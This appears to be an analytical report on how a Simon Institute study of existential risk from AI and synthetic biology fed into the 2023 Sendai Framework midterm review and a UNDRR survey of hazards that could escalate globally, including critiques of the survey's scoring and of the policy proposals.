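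A pandemic could also be "worse than COVID-19" and still be far from existential. By the briefing note's figures, it would have to kill at least 40 times as many people as COVID-19 to count even as a global catastrophe. To cause the irreversible collapse of society, it would probably have to disable food supplies, power and government as well, and to cause extinction it would have to reach people on remote islands. An engineered pandemic that killed 50 million people would be among the worst disasters in history but would fall far short of either threshold. A health minister hardly needs the larger claim to act, since the smaller disaster justifies most of the same precautions.

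The concern about biotechnology is still reasonable. Its hazard is better understood than that of AI, the study's other subject, because epidemics have spread across borders and killed tens of millions of people. It remains uncertain how much synthetic biology adds to the risk.

### What the institute wanted governments to do

Neither the Simon Institute's account nor UNDRR's abstract lists the study's 30 strategies. IRDR's summary of the May talk mentions three improvements in how countries carry out the Sendai Framework but specifies only one, a stronger focus on technological hazards. The commentary that Seifert co-wrote is therefore the clearest statement of the policies the institute's leaders favoured in 2023, though its proposals may or may not include any of the 30 strategies.

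| Type of measure | What Seifert and colleagues propose | Who would have to act | What UNDRR could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research oversight | Scientists justify dual-use risks when they apply for grants or submit papers | Funders and journals | Very little |
| Control of equipment | Sellers check customers, train users and screen DNA orders | Manufacturers and national regulators | A forum for discussion |
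| Company transparency | Firms open their internal safety tests to the authorities | Legislators and companies | Very little |
| Liability and licensing | Developers and distributors pay for the harm their products cause; the riskiest work needs a licence | Legislators, and states acting together | Nothing binding |
| Emergency planning | Laboratories keep spare capacity and rehearse disasters | Laboratories and regulators | Guidance and training |
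| Safety research | Companies and funders devote a third of their resources to it | Legislators, companies and funders | Very little |

"Dual-use" here means that the same knowledge can help or harm people. For example, research on how a virus spreads could be used to develop a vaccine or a weapon.

The rule for benchtop synthesisers is the most developed proposal. The manufacturer would check the buyer's background before selling a machine and then train the users, but someone would still have to screen the sequences they print. Screening is the difficult part, because orders no longer pass through a supplier. A manufacturer could build in a check so that the machine won't print sequences on a list of known dangers, but a determined owner might disable it or sell the machine to someone else. A country that imposed the rule alone would mostly inconvenience its own laboratories while buyers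 went abroad. UNDRR could bring regulators together to discuss a common standard but couldn't require one, and the World Health Organization would have a better claim to lead the work.

Emergency planning is much closer to UNDRR's usual work. Seifert and colleagues want laboratories to prepare for their own disasters and practise with regular simulations. Cities already do this for earthquakes. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses would rehearse a leak with the local hospital, the police and the water company, and might learn, for example, that the hospital has six isolation beds when the plan assumes thirty. UNDRR has the authority to write guidance on such exercises with any state that wants it. This planning would help most in the first days of a local outbreak, and much less once a disease had crossed several borders.

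Liability would have the broadest effect, but its design conflicts with the rest of the commentary's argument. The commentary proposes making developers and distributors legally liable for what their products do, with the cost linked to a company's size and revenue. Amazon or Meta would pay far more than a start-up, so that the rules do not stifle innovation. But the commentary also warns that small groups may soon be able to cause enormous harm. A start-up that sells unscreened synthesisers could help to start the same pandemic as a large company, and a lighter penalty gives it less reason to be careful. Neither firm could pay after a real catastrophe. Requiring insurance might do more, because the insurer would have its own reasons to inspect the laboratory beforehand.

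Stauffer's proposals to the UN meeting in May 2023 were more general. According to the Simon Institute, he asked for more attention to technological risks, better coordination between sectors, more prevention, a role for the private sector and the inclusion of poorer countries. On the private sector, he pointed to the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers sit alongside governments. He also suggested drawing on technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Companies are generally free to ignore an international standard, whereas the atomic agency inspects nuclear plants under legal agreements that took states years to negotiate.

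He told the delegates that none of this necessarily required new knowledge or new processes, only political will. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the speech, in which he called for better models for working with companies and for institutions to "adopt fundamentally new ideas on how we govern risk". The licensing regime that Seifert later proposed would need either a new international body or a large expansion of an existing one. Existing institutions could start on planning, training and research, but the measures that would restrain a careless company would require new powers.

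### Whether existential risk falls within the Sendai Framework

In its abstract, UNDRR emphasised the claim that existential risk and technological hazards are already "within the scope of the Sendai Framework". If that is right, officials who want to work on them need no new mandate.

Paragraph 15 of the Framework supports the claim. A pandemic that began with a laboratory accident would be large-scale, infrequent, man-made and biological, and the paragraph covers all four categories. It would also be strange to read the paragraph as covering a disaster that killed a million people but not one that killed a billion. The diplomats of 2015 probably weren't thinking about AI, but that is a weak objection because governments write broad categories to avoid having to list every future danger.

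Extinction fits the Framework less well than a very large catastrophe does. The fourth priority, on response and recovery, requires survivors who can rebuild. The other three apply to any disaster that people can still prevent. It is reasonable to conclude that the Framework covers the prevention of existential catastrophe but is of no use if prevention fails.

A second difficulty is the word "related". After natural and man-made hazards, paragraph 15 adds "related environmental, technological and biological hazards and risks". Read narrowly, this covers a technological hazard only when it is connected to one of the hazards already mentioned. The Fukushima nuclear accident would qualify because the 2011 tsunami caused it. Earlier wording supports this reading. The Hyogo Framework of 2005 covered hazards "of natural origin and related environmental and technological hazards and risks", where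 "related" plainly tied technological hazards to natural ones.

In 2015, however, states put "man-made hazards" ahead of the word "related", so a dangerous technology can now count under the Framework as a man-made hazard in its own right, even if no natural event such as an earthquake sets it off. The government experts who defined the Framework's terms in 2016 took the same view. They defined technological hazards as arising from industrial conditions, dangerous procedures, infrastructure failures or specific human activities, and included factory explosions and chemical spills. They noted that such hazards "also" may result from a natural event, which implies that a natural event isn't required.

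The broad reading is therefore better, but it covers some parts of the study more clearly than others. Accidents fit easily, because a power grid failure caused by faulty AI is an infrastructure failure and a leaked virus is a biological hazard whoever designed it. The gradual loss of shared knowledge that Stauffer described might count as a slow-onset disaster caused by human activity, though it would be hard to establish when it began or whom it had killed. Deliberate misuse is the most doubtful case, because the experts excluded armed conflict and related situations of social instability from their definition. A germ-warfare attack by one state on another is an act of war and so falls outside the Framework, even if health services would treat the resulting epidemic like any other. It is unclear whether the Framework covers attacks by a lone criminal or a terrorist group. This is a problem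 for the biotechnology case, in which small groups with bad intentions are a leading concern.

Even if everyone agreed that the Framework covers engineered pandemics, UNDRR could address them in its guidance and meetings but would not have to. Paragraph 15 applies to hailstorms and landslides as much as to engineered pandemics and does not rank them. UNDRR catalogued the study under ecosystems, systemic risk and the links between science and policy, but not under technology. In *We can*, UNDRR's head, Kamal Kishore (2025), later urged the field to use AI to deal with the complexity of disaster risk. That use of AI is as much within the Framework's scope as the danger the study described.

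States had not used the permission either. Stauffer told the May 2023 meeting that his institute had analysed the text of all the national reports submitted to the Sendai Framework's midterm review, and that almost none mentioned technological risk. He took this as a failure to carry out an agreement that already covered the subject. But how governments applied the framework over eight years is also evidence of what they thought they had agreed to, and a diplomat could have used the same reports to argue that the agreement had never covered AI.

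## From the study to the Sendai midterm review of 2023

The study was one submission to a review that governments had already ordered. According to UNDRR's *The Reports of the Midterm Review*, the General Assembly had invited states to assess "progress, gaps and challenges" in carrying out the Sendai Framework and to share their findings with UNDRR for a report. The United Nations' *Main findings and recommendations of the midterm review* (2023) went to the General Assembly on 31 January, and UNDRR published a longer report in March. Governments then met in New York from 17 to 19 May, where they adopted a political declaration and heard two speakers warn about AI.

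The wording had become less specific by the time of the declaration. The Simon Institute had named existential risk, AI and synthetic biology, and had proposed 30 strategies for governing the technologies. The nearest phrase in IISD's detailed summary of the declaration is "new, emerging, and future disaster risks".

### The review report

According to the Simon Institute, the March report refers to the study "several times" and mentions existential risks, dual-use applications in synthetic biology and risks from advanced AI. If so, all of the study's main subjects made it into that report. The institute gives no count or page numbers, so the references could be footnotes or pages of argument.

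Where the references appear matters more than how many there are. An official with little time will probably read a report's recommendations first, so one recommendation that health ministries screen DNA orders would do more than ten mentions in a chapter on how the world is changing. The institute claims only that the report mentions these subjects. It was publicising its own success, so it would very likely have said if UNDRR had recommended that a government or company do something about AI.

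UNDRR had asked for the study, so the citations are not an independent opinion on whether AI is an existential risk.

The institute expected the report to provide "internationally legitimate substance" for people who wanted the UN to address technological risks. This was reasonable, since delegates would find it harder to ignore a UN report on an agreement their own governments had joined than a colleague who told them that a small non-profit in Geneva was worried about AI. Some government would still have to use the report in this way.

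AI does not seem to have been among the report's main messages. According to IISD, the report found that fewer people were dying in disasters, at least before COVID-19, and that more countries had disaster strategies and early warning systems. But countries were not on track to meet the Framework's aims. A video about the findings, shown to delegates in New York, described gaps in the understanding of risk, governance, finance, investment and early warning. Weak governance of AI could fit under one of these headings, but ministers would probably not see it there unless they already knew about the problem.

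The timing did not help either, because the UN circulated the first draft of the declaration on 6 March, the same month that UNDRR published the long report. Diplomats had had the shorter report to the General Assembly since January, but the institute does not claim that its study appears there.

### What governments reported

States sent UNDRR voluntary national reports, and the office also collected examples of good practice from them. These reports are the best available evidence of what governments thought the review was about. Stauffer told the New York meeting that almost none of the reports mentioned technological risk.

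His claim is hard to assess because the Simon Institute's published extract from the speech does not give the number of reports, the search terms, the number of mentions or a definition of "technological risk".

The result could depend on what counts as a technological hazard. The government experts who defined the Framework's terms in 2016 included factory explosions and chemical spills, and it would be very surprising if almost no country had mentioned any of those in a review of its disaster planning. Stauffer probably meant emerging technologies such as AI and synthetic biology, since the rest of his speech was about them. It would be unsurprising if disaster agencies had rarely mentioned those in 2022.

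The choice of method could matter nearly as much. A computer search for the phrase "technological risk" would miss a paragraph about a burst dam, and a search in English would miss a report in Spanish. A person reading every report would catch both, but might be unsure how to classify a chemical leak caused by a river flood.

If the finding is right and governments did leave AI out, they may have been neglecting a real danger, as Stauffer thought. The General Assembly's request may also explain the omission. It had asked governments about progress, gaps and challenges in carrying out an existing agreement, and a ministry that had done nothing about AI had no progress to describe. The ministry could have listed AI as a gap, but it had little reason to volunteer a failing that nobody had asked about.

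If almost no state raised technological risk, the passages on AI and synthetic biology in the March report must have come mostly from other contributors, such as the institute itself. UNDRR was free to use this material because the review was not limited to governments. But hardly any of the diplomats who negotiated the declaration came from a government that had included the subject in its own report.

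### The meeting in New York

The General Assembly adopted the declaration on Thursday 18 May. The panel that discussed AI met the next day, too late to change the text, so it could influence only what came afterwards.

AI was a minor subject at the meeting. UNDRR also ran a series of informal events called the Risk Reduction Hub, which covered 18 topics, including gender, migration, online education, the needs of landlocked countries and "risk-proofing sustainable development". None of the 18 was about the dangers of new technology. Kamal Kishore, who later became head of UNDRR, attended for India's disaster authority and spoke at a Hub event about mangroves. In its analysis of the meeting, IISD puts "emerging fears over artificial intelligence" at the end of a list of troubles that includes war, pollution and great-power rivalry. It also reports that almost every delegate could name a drought,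 storm, heatwave or similar event in their own country in the previous year.

Most of the people best placed to act on the study's concerns were absent from the midterm review. According to IISD, government ministers came largely from disaster or development departments, and business and finance ministries were mostly absent. Health leaders were also less visible than some participants had expected. In most governments, disaster ministers do not oversee software companies or virus laboratories.

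Friday's third panel was about strategic foresight, preparing for several possible futures instead of relying on a single forecast. Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, chaired it. Elizabeth Riley, who heads the Caribbean's disaster agency, asked for money and technical help so small island states could plan this way. Shalini Dhyani, an Indian environmental scientist, spoke about using ecosystems to reduce disaster risk. The other two speakers, Duncan Cass-Beggs and Maxime Stauffer, talked about AI.

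The Simon Institute later wrote that "several panelists" had called on disaster specialists to do more about technological risk. According to IISD, only two of the panel's four speakers discussed the subject, and one of them was the head of the Simon Institute.

### Why Cass-Beggs wanted disaster officials involved

IISD lists Cass-Beggs as the OECD's counsellor for strategic foresight. According to the Simon Institute, which quotes his remarks, he began by telling delegates that the people working most closely on the latest AI systems were very concerned. He said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was discussing the issue with US senators, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning, had just left Google to warn the public. He added that thousands of experts had signed an open letter asking for a pause in developing the most dangerous kinds of AI.

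These examples are good evidence that informed people were worried, but weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe was, and Altman's company was still building the systems he was discussing with the senators. They were probably enough to justify a closer look by disaster officials, many of whom may never have thought about AI as a hazard.

Cass-Beggs accepted that the problem might seem too big for the Sendai Framework, and said it was too big for anyone to deal with alone. His main point was that AI risk had no "obvious home within government, or within the UN system". The departments most involved with AI were usually trying to promote it, and few were thinking about where it might lead. Disaster officials have no such conflict of interest. He wanted "a strong voice" from them on why governments should take the risk seriously, and said AI developers could not make decisions about risk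 on behalf of humanity.

This is a good argument for someone to speak up, though it is less clear why that should be disaster officials. They do have experience planning for rare events and asking ministers for money to prevent something that may never happen, and they know how badly things go when a warning reaches the wrong office. A national disaster agency could add a large AI failure to the country's list of major risks and ask the electricity company how it would run the grid if its software stopped working. But it could not judge whether a new AI model was safe to release, and it would have no power to stop the company from releasing it.

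Cass-Beggs expected regulation to begin in the United States and then spread through international agreement, and he thought it might take a global coalition to press the leading AI powers to behave responsibly. Disaster officials would help build the political pressure and leave regulation to others. This was more realistic than asking UNDRR to govern AI, but it would still have been a lot to ask of many delegates. Mozambique's environment minister told a Hub event that 11 cyclones had struck her country since 2015, and a minister in that position may prefer to use her influence with rich countries to get money for the next cyclone.

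### Stauffer's five proposals

Stauffer argued more broadly that human beings were changing the environment, biology and language, and that in doing so "we threaten our own existence".

He made five proposals, on technological risk, coordination, prevention, the private sector and inclusion. The declaration had been adopted the day before, so it made sense that he tied most of them to UN processes other than the Sendai Framework. He said governments could discuss technological risk at the summit on the Sustainable Development Goals that September, and could consider new institutions for prevention at the Summit of the Future in 2024, a meeting on reforming international cooperation. For inclusion he suggested the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology that was then still under discussion, and a coming conference of small island states. He based only the coordination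 proposal mainly on the Framework, which he said already covered technological risks and needed better implementation.

He said that disaster response was very expensive but "generally works", whereas the severity of technological risks would make prevention more and more important. His argument for prevention is convincing for an engineered pandemic, which could reach every continent before anyone had a vaccine. His claim that response generally works would have surprised some of his listeners. Governments had just recognised in their declaration that conventional approaches to managing disasters were no longer adequate. IISD reports that a single disaster can use up a substantial part of some developing countries' annual budgets, and quotes a delegate from the global south who said it felt as if "our money is just going up in smoke".

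Stauffer called inclusion his most important proposal. He argued that new technology widens inequality and that inequality makes risks worse, so governments should reduce AI risks and the digital divide together. Small island states need access to technology but are also "extremely exposed" to its risks. An island that runs its port, banks and hospital on foreign software may have nobody who can repair it and little influence over the company that sold it. Better access would bring the island the benefits of AI, but it would also make the island more dependent on that software unless it gained engineers and a say in the rules. The proposal therefore requires expertise and influence as well as wider access, which is much easier to deliver.

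### India's reply

Pramod Kumar Mishra, India's representative, agreed that AI carried some risks and asked how governments should balance them against the benefits. The Simon Institute quotes him as saying that regulators talked about restrictions while policymakers often saw great potential. He asked whether the aim was to "create a fear that it can destroy the whole world" or to encourage the technology. He compared AI with nuclear energy and the internet and, according to IISD, also drew on debates about cryptocurrency. He thought an approach centred on people could partly ease some of the concerns about rapid technological change.

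Mishra's comparisons do not all support the same policy. Governments got electricity from nuclear energy while licensing every plant and accepting international inspections, so someone who favours strict rules for AI could cite the same example. The internet spread with far lighter controls and, as he said, brought cyberattacks along with development. Neither example quite answers the Simon Institute's argument, because the study was about disasters after which there might be no chance to learn, and societies have survived every cyberattack so far and could learn from each one.

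Mishra had a point about fear, though. A government that hears mainly that AI could end the world may turn down a system that would give villages an extra day's warning of a flood. People would die, and the refusal might do nothing to reduce the risk from AI companies on another continent. India also asked whether too much attention to risk might unintentionally prevent development.

Stauffer replied that risks and opportunities should not be seen as a trade-off. He was right about some measures. A laboratory network that detects new diseases is useful whether the next outbreak is natural or engineered, and it also helps a country's development. But if a company has to test a medical AI system for six months before selling it, patients who would have benefited must wait. UNDRR's abstract of his study had compared the risks of new technologies with their benefits, which makes little sense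 if there is no trade-off. Cass-Beggs gave a better answer when he said that governments should focus on both at once, which leaves room for the balancing that Mishra wanted. He also asked for more work on assessing global risk so that it did not "fall between the cracks".

All three men thought that AI would bring benefits and risks, so their views were closer than Mishra's question about fear suggests. Stauffer had said in his speech that AI could help countries meet their development goals. The three disagreed about how much prominence to give the worst case.

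Few governments joined the discussion, which matters more for the study's ideas. China, Mexico and India spoke from the floor. According to IISD's summary, China talked about data and the political will to act on foresight, and Mexico talked about identifying risks and explaining them to the public. Only India addressed AI, and it had reservations. IISD does not record any government at the panel asking UNDRR or anyone else to take up the subject.

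### The official summary of the panel

The Simon Institute says the panel sent "a strong message". As proof, it quotes one sentence from the official summary, according to which panellists encouraged the disaster risk reduction community to use strategic foresight and "to incorporate and advocate for technological risk management approaches".

In this sentence, the panellists ask a whole professional community to act. The institute does not claim that the review report contains any such request. But the community has no minister or budget and cannot be held to any commitment. Existential risk, AI and synthetic biology are missing from the sentence. India's reservation is also missing, perhaps because Mishra was not a panellist.

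The wording is also ambiguous. People who had heard Stauffer and Cass-Beggs would take "technological risk management" to mean managing the risks that come from technology, but others could take it to mean using technology to manage risks, for example by tracking storms with satellites. Many more people in the field already do the latter, and they could read the sentence as encouragement to continue. The institute chose this sentence to show what the panel had achieved, so the rest of the summary probably contains nothing stronger on the subject.

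### What governments put in the declaration

Australia and Indonesia led the negotiations on the declaration in the months before the meeting. The declaration is 11 pages long and follows the Framework's four priorities. IISD's summary of it does not mention AI, synthetic biology or existential risk. IISD could have left out a passing phrase, but it probably would have included a paragraph on AI, since it mentioned mental health support, a G20 working group and an index of small islands' vulnerability.

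Under the first priority, governments emphasise the need to strengthen "awareness and understanding" of "new, emerging, and future disaster risks". The phrase would cover AI, but also a new crop disease or a heatwave in a city that has never had one. IISD lists this among general efforts, separately from the steps that the declaration calls on states to take, which include better data on hazards and the monitoring of systemic risk, cascading effects and "multiple risk drivers". A government already worried about AI could cite any of these phrases to justify studying it, but they would give other governments no reason to start.

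Technology appears mainly as something countries need more of. Governments regret insufficient access to it, stress the role of science, technology and innovation, and want more transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", which means that whoever owns the technology can refuse. Technology transfer had already caused disagreement in 2016, when the United States dissociated itself from paragraphs on the subject in the working group on terminology. On this evidence, governments had bargained over who should get technology but had not raised the study's question of whether some of it should exist in its current form.

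The declaration does more to address the study's concern about biology, though it doesn't name it. In it, governments call on states to strengthen prevention, preparedness, response and recovery for health emergencies, and stress that disaster and health agencies should work together more closely. A hospital that prepares for an influenza pandemic will be better prepared for an engineered one. The declaration leaves a gap in preventing engineered pandemics at the source, as nothing in IISD's summary deals with laboratories, DNA synthesis or the companies that sell the equipment.

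The way the UN negotiates makes this sort of outcome likely. Diplomats wanted a text that the General Assembly could adopt without a vote, so each delegation had some power to hold up a paragraph it disliked. The easiest way to resolve an objection is usually to choose a broader word. No delegation would object to "emerging risks", but "risks from advanced AI" would raise the question of whose companies were building it. Negotiators also prefer terms that states have accepted before, because every delegation has to ask its capital for instructions on a new one. The UN had no agreed definition of existential risk in 2023, so diplomats would have had to settle on one before they could discuss what to do about it.

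A subject also needs a government to sponsor it. Small island states have pressed for years for recognition of their vulnerability. Finance came up in almost every session in New York, and Algeria was among the governments that wanted more of the money to go to prevention. Both subjects are in the declaration. A non-profit, a foresight specialist and the staff of a UN office made the case for including AI, but none of them had a seat at the negotiations. The countries with the largest AI companies had little reason to invite international attention to those companies, and countries that hoped to catch up had Mishra's reason to be wary.

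It's therefore more likely that nobody asked for AI to be included than that someone struck it out. IISD reports no dispute over AI and says the declaration passed "without incident". If no government asked, supporters who try again would need to find one that will, rather than win over a government that blocked the subject or wait for it to change its mind.

IISD's summary does not record the officials who closed the meeting raising the subject either. Mami Mizutori, whose office had requested the study, spoke about prevention, public budgets and private investment. Csaba Kőrösi, the President of the General Assembly, came closer when he called on states to set up permanent bodies for assessing and managing risk "at the highest national level" by 2030. Such a body, reporting to a prime minister instead of a disaster agency, might be able to question a technology ministry about AI. But the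 proposal was his own, and IISD does not list it among the declaration's commitments.

The review neither required nor prohibited UNDRR work on AI or synthetic biology. Governments had called on UN bodies to give more support, including technical support, for carrying out the Framework. UNDRR could cite that request and the line about emerging risks to justify spending staff time on catastrophic risk, but it would have to decide to do so itself.

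## The follow-up survey of hazards that could escalate worldwide

UNDRR was already well into a second publication on catastrophic risk when governments met in New York in May 2023. Stauffer and colleagues released this briefing note, *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, on 14 September, and UNDRR later held an event about it, the *Global Risk Dialogue*. The Simon Institute had argued in its earlier study that two technologies belonged on the disaster agenda. For the note, Stauffer and his co-authors asked specialists which of the 302 hazards on UNDRR's reference list could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. AI was not on the list, so the survey could not directly test the study's main concern.

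### Partners and method

Stauffer and colleagues produced the note for UNDRR, the International Science Council, the Simon Institute and the Cambridge research centre CSER. UNDRR and the Council had compiled the hazard list. The survey went to expert groups linked to UNDRR. The Simon Institute paid for the survey and the literature review.

For the review, Sundaram and Mani gathered publications from the small field that explicitly discusses existential or global catastrophic risk. In the version they published in 2025, a Scopus search up to 2024 found 455 documents on "existential risk" and 131 on "global catastrophic risk". Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8 per cent of this literature and authors in Africa for 1.1 per cent. A survey of people outside this group of authors could therefore add to the review's findings.

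Experts also discussed the project in two online consultations. In September 2022, they could challenge the approach and help refine the survey before it went out. On 17 March 2023, they commented on the results. Stauffer and colleagues do not report changing the results afterwards.

The paper on the follow-up survey uses 254 of the responses received. It does not report how many people were invited, how many replied or why some replies were left out.

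### Where the 302 hazards came from

UNDRR and the International Science Council started the list in 2019, after finding that governments mostly reported natural hazards even though the Sendai Framework covers many more. Virginia Murray, the public health professor whom one commenter credited with interesting UNDRR in existential risk, chaired the working group, which published its results in UNDRR's *Hazard Definition & Classification Review* (2020). According to the Council, the Hazard Information Profiles, which define and describe each hazard in a standard format, launched in October 2021. The survey used this original list, not the later edition announced in UNDRR's *UN releases updated guide to 282 global hazards*.

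To be listed, a hazard had to be able to affect a whole community, have measurable limits in space and time, and be something people could take measures against. Measles met all three criteria, but thunderstorm asthma was excluded because it tends to affect scattered individuals and has no specific preventive measures.

The working group also excluded complex human processes such as a global financial crisis, compound and cascading hazards (in which one event sets off another), and underlying drivers of risk such as climate change. This was sensible for a reference list, since a statistician recording flood deaths needs to know what counts as a flood. But it was awkward for the survey, which searched the list for hazards that could start a cascade, because Stauffer and colleagues conclude that combinations of hazards and vulnerabilities, not single hazards, would cause a global catastrophe.

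The working group expanded the list beyond what governments had agreed by adding terms for violence and conflict, which the states' experts had left out. It did so partly because some governments were already reporting them. UNDRR acknowledged "potential sensitivities" over the addition. The note's clearest result concerned war, which respondents could choose only because these terms had been added.

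### How the scoring worked

Respondents indicated whether a hazard had escalation potential. Stauffer and colleagues then calculated the level of agreement for each hazard:

agreement = yes answers ÷ (yes answers + no answers)

For international armed conflict, 26 people answered yes and nobody answered no, so the score was 100 per cent. For flash floods, 38 answered yes and 39 answered no, so the score was 38 ÷ 77, or 49 per cent. The team dropped any hazard with fewer than five responses, and the note lists the ten remaining hazards with the highest scores.

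The "agreement" score is the share of yes answers, so its name is slightly misleading. If 26 people had all said that a hazard could not escalate, they would have agreed completely, but the hazard would have scored zero. The note's table also calls the ten hazards the "most reported", but it includes armed conflict and leaves out flash floods, which more people chose.

More seriously, the score ignores how many people answered. A hazard with five yes answers and no dissent would also have scored 100 per cent, on much weaker evidence than the 26 answers for war.

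A standard calculation shows how much weaker. Suppose that the respondents are a random sample from a larger group of specialists, and that a share *p* of this group would answer yes. The chance that *n* respondents all answer yes is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. The lower end of an exact 95 per cent confidence interval is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 2.5 per cent:

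lower bound = 0.025^(1/*n*)

With 26 unanimous answers, the lower bound is about 87 per cent, so it is reasonable to conclude that a large majority of the wider group would say yes. With five, it is about 48 per cent, so the wider group could be evenly split, as the respondents were on flash floods.

The rule can also put hazards in the wrong order. A hazard with 30 yes answers and one no scores 97 per cent and ranks below a hazard with five yes answers and none against, even though the lower bound is about 83 per cent for the first and 48 per cent for the second.

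With 302 hazards in the survey, some could also have ranked highly by luck. If every hazard had received exactly five answers and every respondent had tossed a coin, each hazard would have had a 1 in 32 chance of a perfect score, and about nine would have got one. The real survey cannot have been that bad, since armed conflict and flash floods both drew many more answers. But Stauffer and colleagues give the counts for only those two hazards, so readers can't tell from the note whether harmful algal blooms, for example, made the top ten on 40 answers or on five. A table of all the counts would have shown this. Even without one, ranking the hazards by their lower bounds would have kept those with few answers from rising to the top.

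### Who answered, and what they meant by yes

The calculation treats the respondents as a random sample, but they came from UNDRR's own networks and chose whether to reply. They worked in six sectors, including government, academia and business, and no sector accounted for much more than a third of them. Only 1 per cent, or two or three people, came from the Middle East and North Africa, a region with long experience of war, which the survey found to be a leading danger.

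UNDRR's networks may also have had too few specialists in the relevant hazards. In 2020, UNDRR admitted that traditional disaster networks did not necessarily include people working on societal, biological or technological hazards, and that its review had lacked expertise on societal hazards in particular. Nine of the survey's top ten hazards belong to those three categories.

Most of the 254 respondents did not answer about most hazards. Only a tenth answered about armed conflict, and fewer than a third about flash floods. If people answered mainly about their own fields, comparing the scores means comparing the opinions of different groups. Specialists may also be inclined to think their own subject is important, although half of those who answered about floods said that floods could not escalate worldwide.

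The other half are harder to explain, because it is hard to see how a flash flood could meet the note's definition of a global catastrophe. Some of the 38 may have imagined a flood that set off a long chain of other failures, but more likely, many took "escalation" to mean that a local emergency could become a large disaster. If so, respondents may have used the same looser meaning for other hazards, and a high score would mean only that specialists thought a hazard could get much worse.

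Even if every respondent had used the strict definition, agreement would not measure probability. Astronomers might all agree that a large enough asteroid could end civilisation, but that none is likely to hit the Earth for a million years. Agreement does not measure severity either, because one respondent may say yes thinking of 800 million deaths and another thinking of extinction.

One reason not to ask for probabilities was that existing estimates are disputed. Sundaram and Mani describe the best-known attempt, by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6, with AI at about 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30. Critics said these estimates were subjective and did not take enough account of the evidence. A yes-or-no question avoids false precision, but a finance minister can't use the answers to decide which danger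 should get money first.

Stauffer and colleagues write that the order of the ten hazards implies no ranking and that the list is not exhaustive. However, they say in their summary that this minority of hazards "warrants focus", and they later recommend concentrating resources on the most critical threats. A government that used the survey's list to follow this advice would prioritize algal blooms and have no reason to track asteroids.

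### The ten hazards

The list contains one geological hazard, three biological, four technological and two social. The table's third column summarises how each hazard could do harm, according to the note, and the fourth gives the note's largest figure for its scale.

| Type | Hazard | How it could do harm | Scale given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geological | Volcanic gases and aerosols | A very large eruption dims sunlight, cools the surface and ruins harvests | 1 to 2.9 billion people with less to eat |
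| Biological | Deadly pandemics | A natural or engineered pathogen spreads and overwhelms hospitals | None |
| Biological | Antimicrobial resistance | Drugs stop working, so an outbreak is harder to contain | 4.95 million associated deaths in 2019 |
| Biological | Harmful algal blooms | Toxins and lack of oxygen kill fish and contaminate seafood | None |
| Technological | Nuclear agents and nuclear winter | Soot from burning targets blocks sunlight and crops fail | Up to 5 billion deaths from hunger |
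| Technological | Radiation agents | Fallout or a reactor accident contaminates land and people | Thousands of square kilometres |
| Technological | Infrastructure disruption | Attacks, faults or solar flares cut communications and power | None |
| Technological | Internet of things hazards | Attackers disable connected devices used by hospitals, banks and power companies | None |
| Social | International armed conflict | War destroys services, draws in other states and may turn nuclear | None |
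| Social | Environmental degradation from conflict | Pollution, lost forests and failed governance prolong instability | None |

In the table, only nuclear winter has a death toll above the threshold of 10 per cent of humanity, with five billion deaths, or more than 60 per cent of the world's population. The figure for resistant infections is high, but at 4.95 million deaths a year, it would take more than 160 years to reach 800 million. Stauffer and colleagues' main argument about resistance is that it could turn an ordinary outbreak into a pandemic. That is a reasonable concern, but it makes resistance a contributor to another hazard on the list.

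The worst outcomes that Stauffer and colleagues describe for algal blooms and the internet of things are not global catastrophes. They conclude that blooms could become "a major environmental crisis" and that connected devices could lead to "significant cybersecurity crises". Either could be very expensive. But to meet the note's definition, a crisis in fisheries or computer security would have to disable food supplies or power across much of the world, and Stauffer and colleagues do not explain in any detail how that could happen.

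Several of the ten hazards also overlap. A nuclear war would involve four of them at once (international armed conflict, nuclear agents, radiation and environmental damage). Attacks on connected devices are one way to disrupt infrastructure, and drug resistance makes a pandemic harder to treat. Grouping the overlapping hazards leaves closer to five dangers: war, disease, infrastructure failure, volcanic eruptions and algal blooms.

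The volcanic entry shows how easily the probability of a hazard can be mistaken for the probability of a catastrophe. Stauffer and colleagues give the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more as 1 in 6 per century. Sundaram and Mani contrast this figure, from a paper that Mani co-wrote, with Ord's 1 in 10,000, and report the paper's argument that such low estimates lead governments to neglect volcanoes. But both figures could be right, because Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe rather than of an eruption. Tambora, in Indonesia, erupted at about magnitude 7 in 1815 and caused famine, but killed far less than a tenth of humanity.

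Meteor impact is the most surprising omission. It was among the 302 hazards, and UNDRR had described asteroid impacts as capable, very rarely, of "mass extinction on a global scale". Fewer than five people may have answered about it, or enough of them may have said no because an impact is so unlikely. Either way, the survey missed a hazard that few people doubt could cause extinction. Stauffer and colleagues write that their results align with the academic literature, but the research areas they list clearly cover only three of the ten hazards: volcanoes, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The other two areas they list, AI and climate change, had no scores.

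In the literature review, Sundaram and Mani describe a 2018 proposal by Shahar Avin and colleagues to classify catastrophes by how prevention fails, how the harm spreads and which critical system fails. An asteroid, for instance, is catastrophic if nobody can deflect it, its dust spreads around the world and the loss of sunlight stops food production. This method might have worked better for the survey, since a respondent who had to fill in all three parts for a flash flood would probably have seen that it did not belong. The survey was also meant to identify mechanisms, but the note does not report respondents' answers on this separately, and its descriptions of the hazards rely on published research.

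### Why AI had no score

Respondents could score only the hazards on the list. Some pointed out that climate change and AI were missing, and Stauffer and colleagues added both to the note as "drivers" of risk, but did not report how many respondents had raised the subject. Because AI was not on the list, the survey did not rank it against the other hazards or count the people who thought it could not cause a global catastrophe.

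Climate change was left out because of the working group's rule against underlying drivers. Stauffer and colleagues suggest only that AI was probably missing because it groups together many hazards or is still emerging. Their examples vary widely, from engineered pathogens and surveillance systems to economic crashes and conflict. Specific entries, such as the failure of an AI system that controls a power grid, would have been easier to answer and more useful to a government than a single question about AI.

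The timing may also have influenced the answers. The survey took place between the two consultations, and ChatGPT came out partway through that period. Some respondents may have added AI because it was in the news, though that would not make them wrong to include it.

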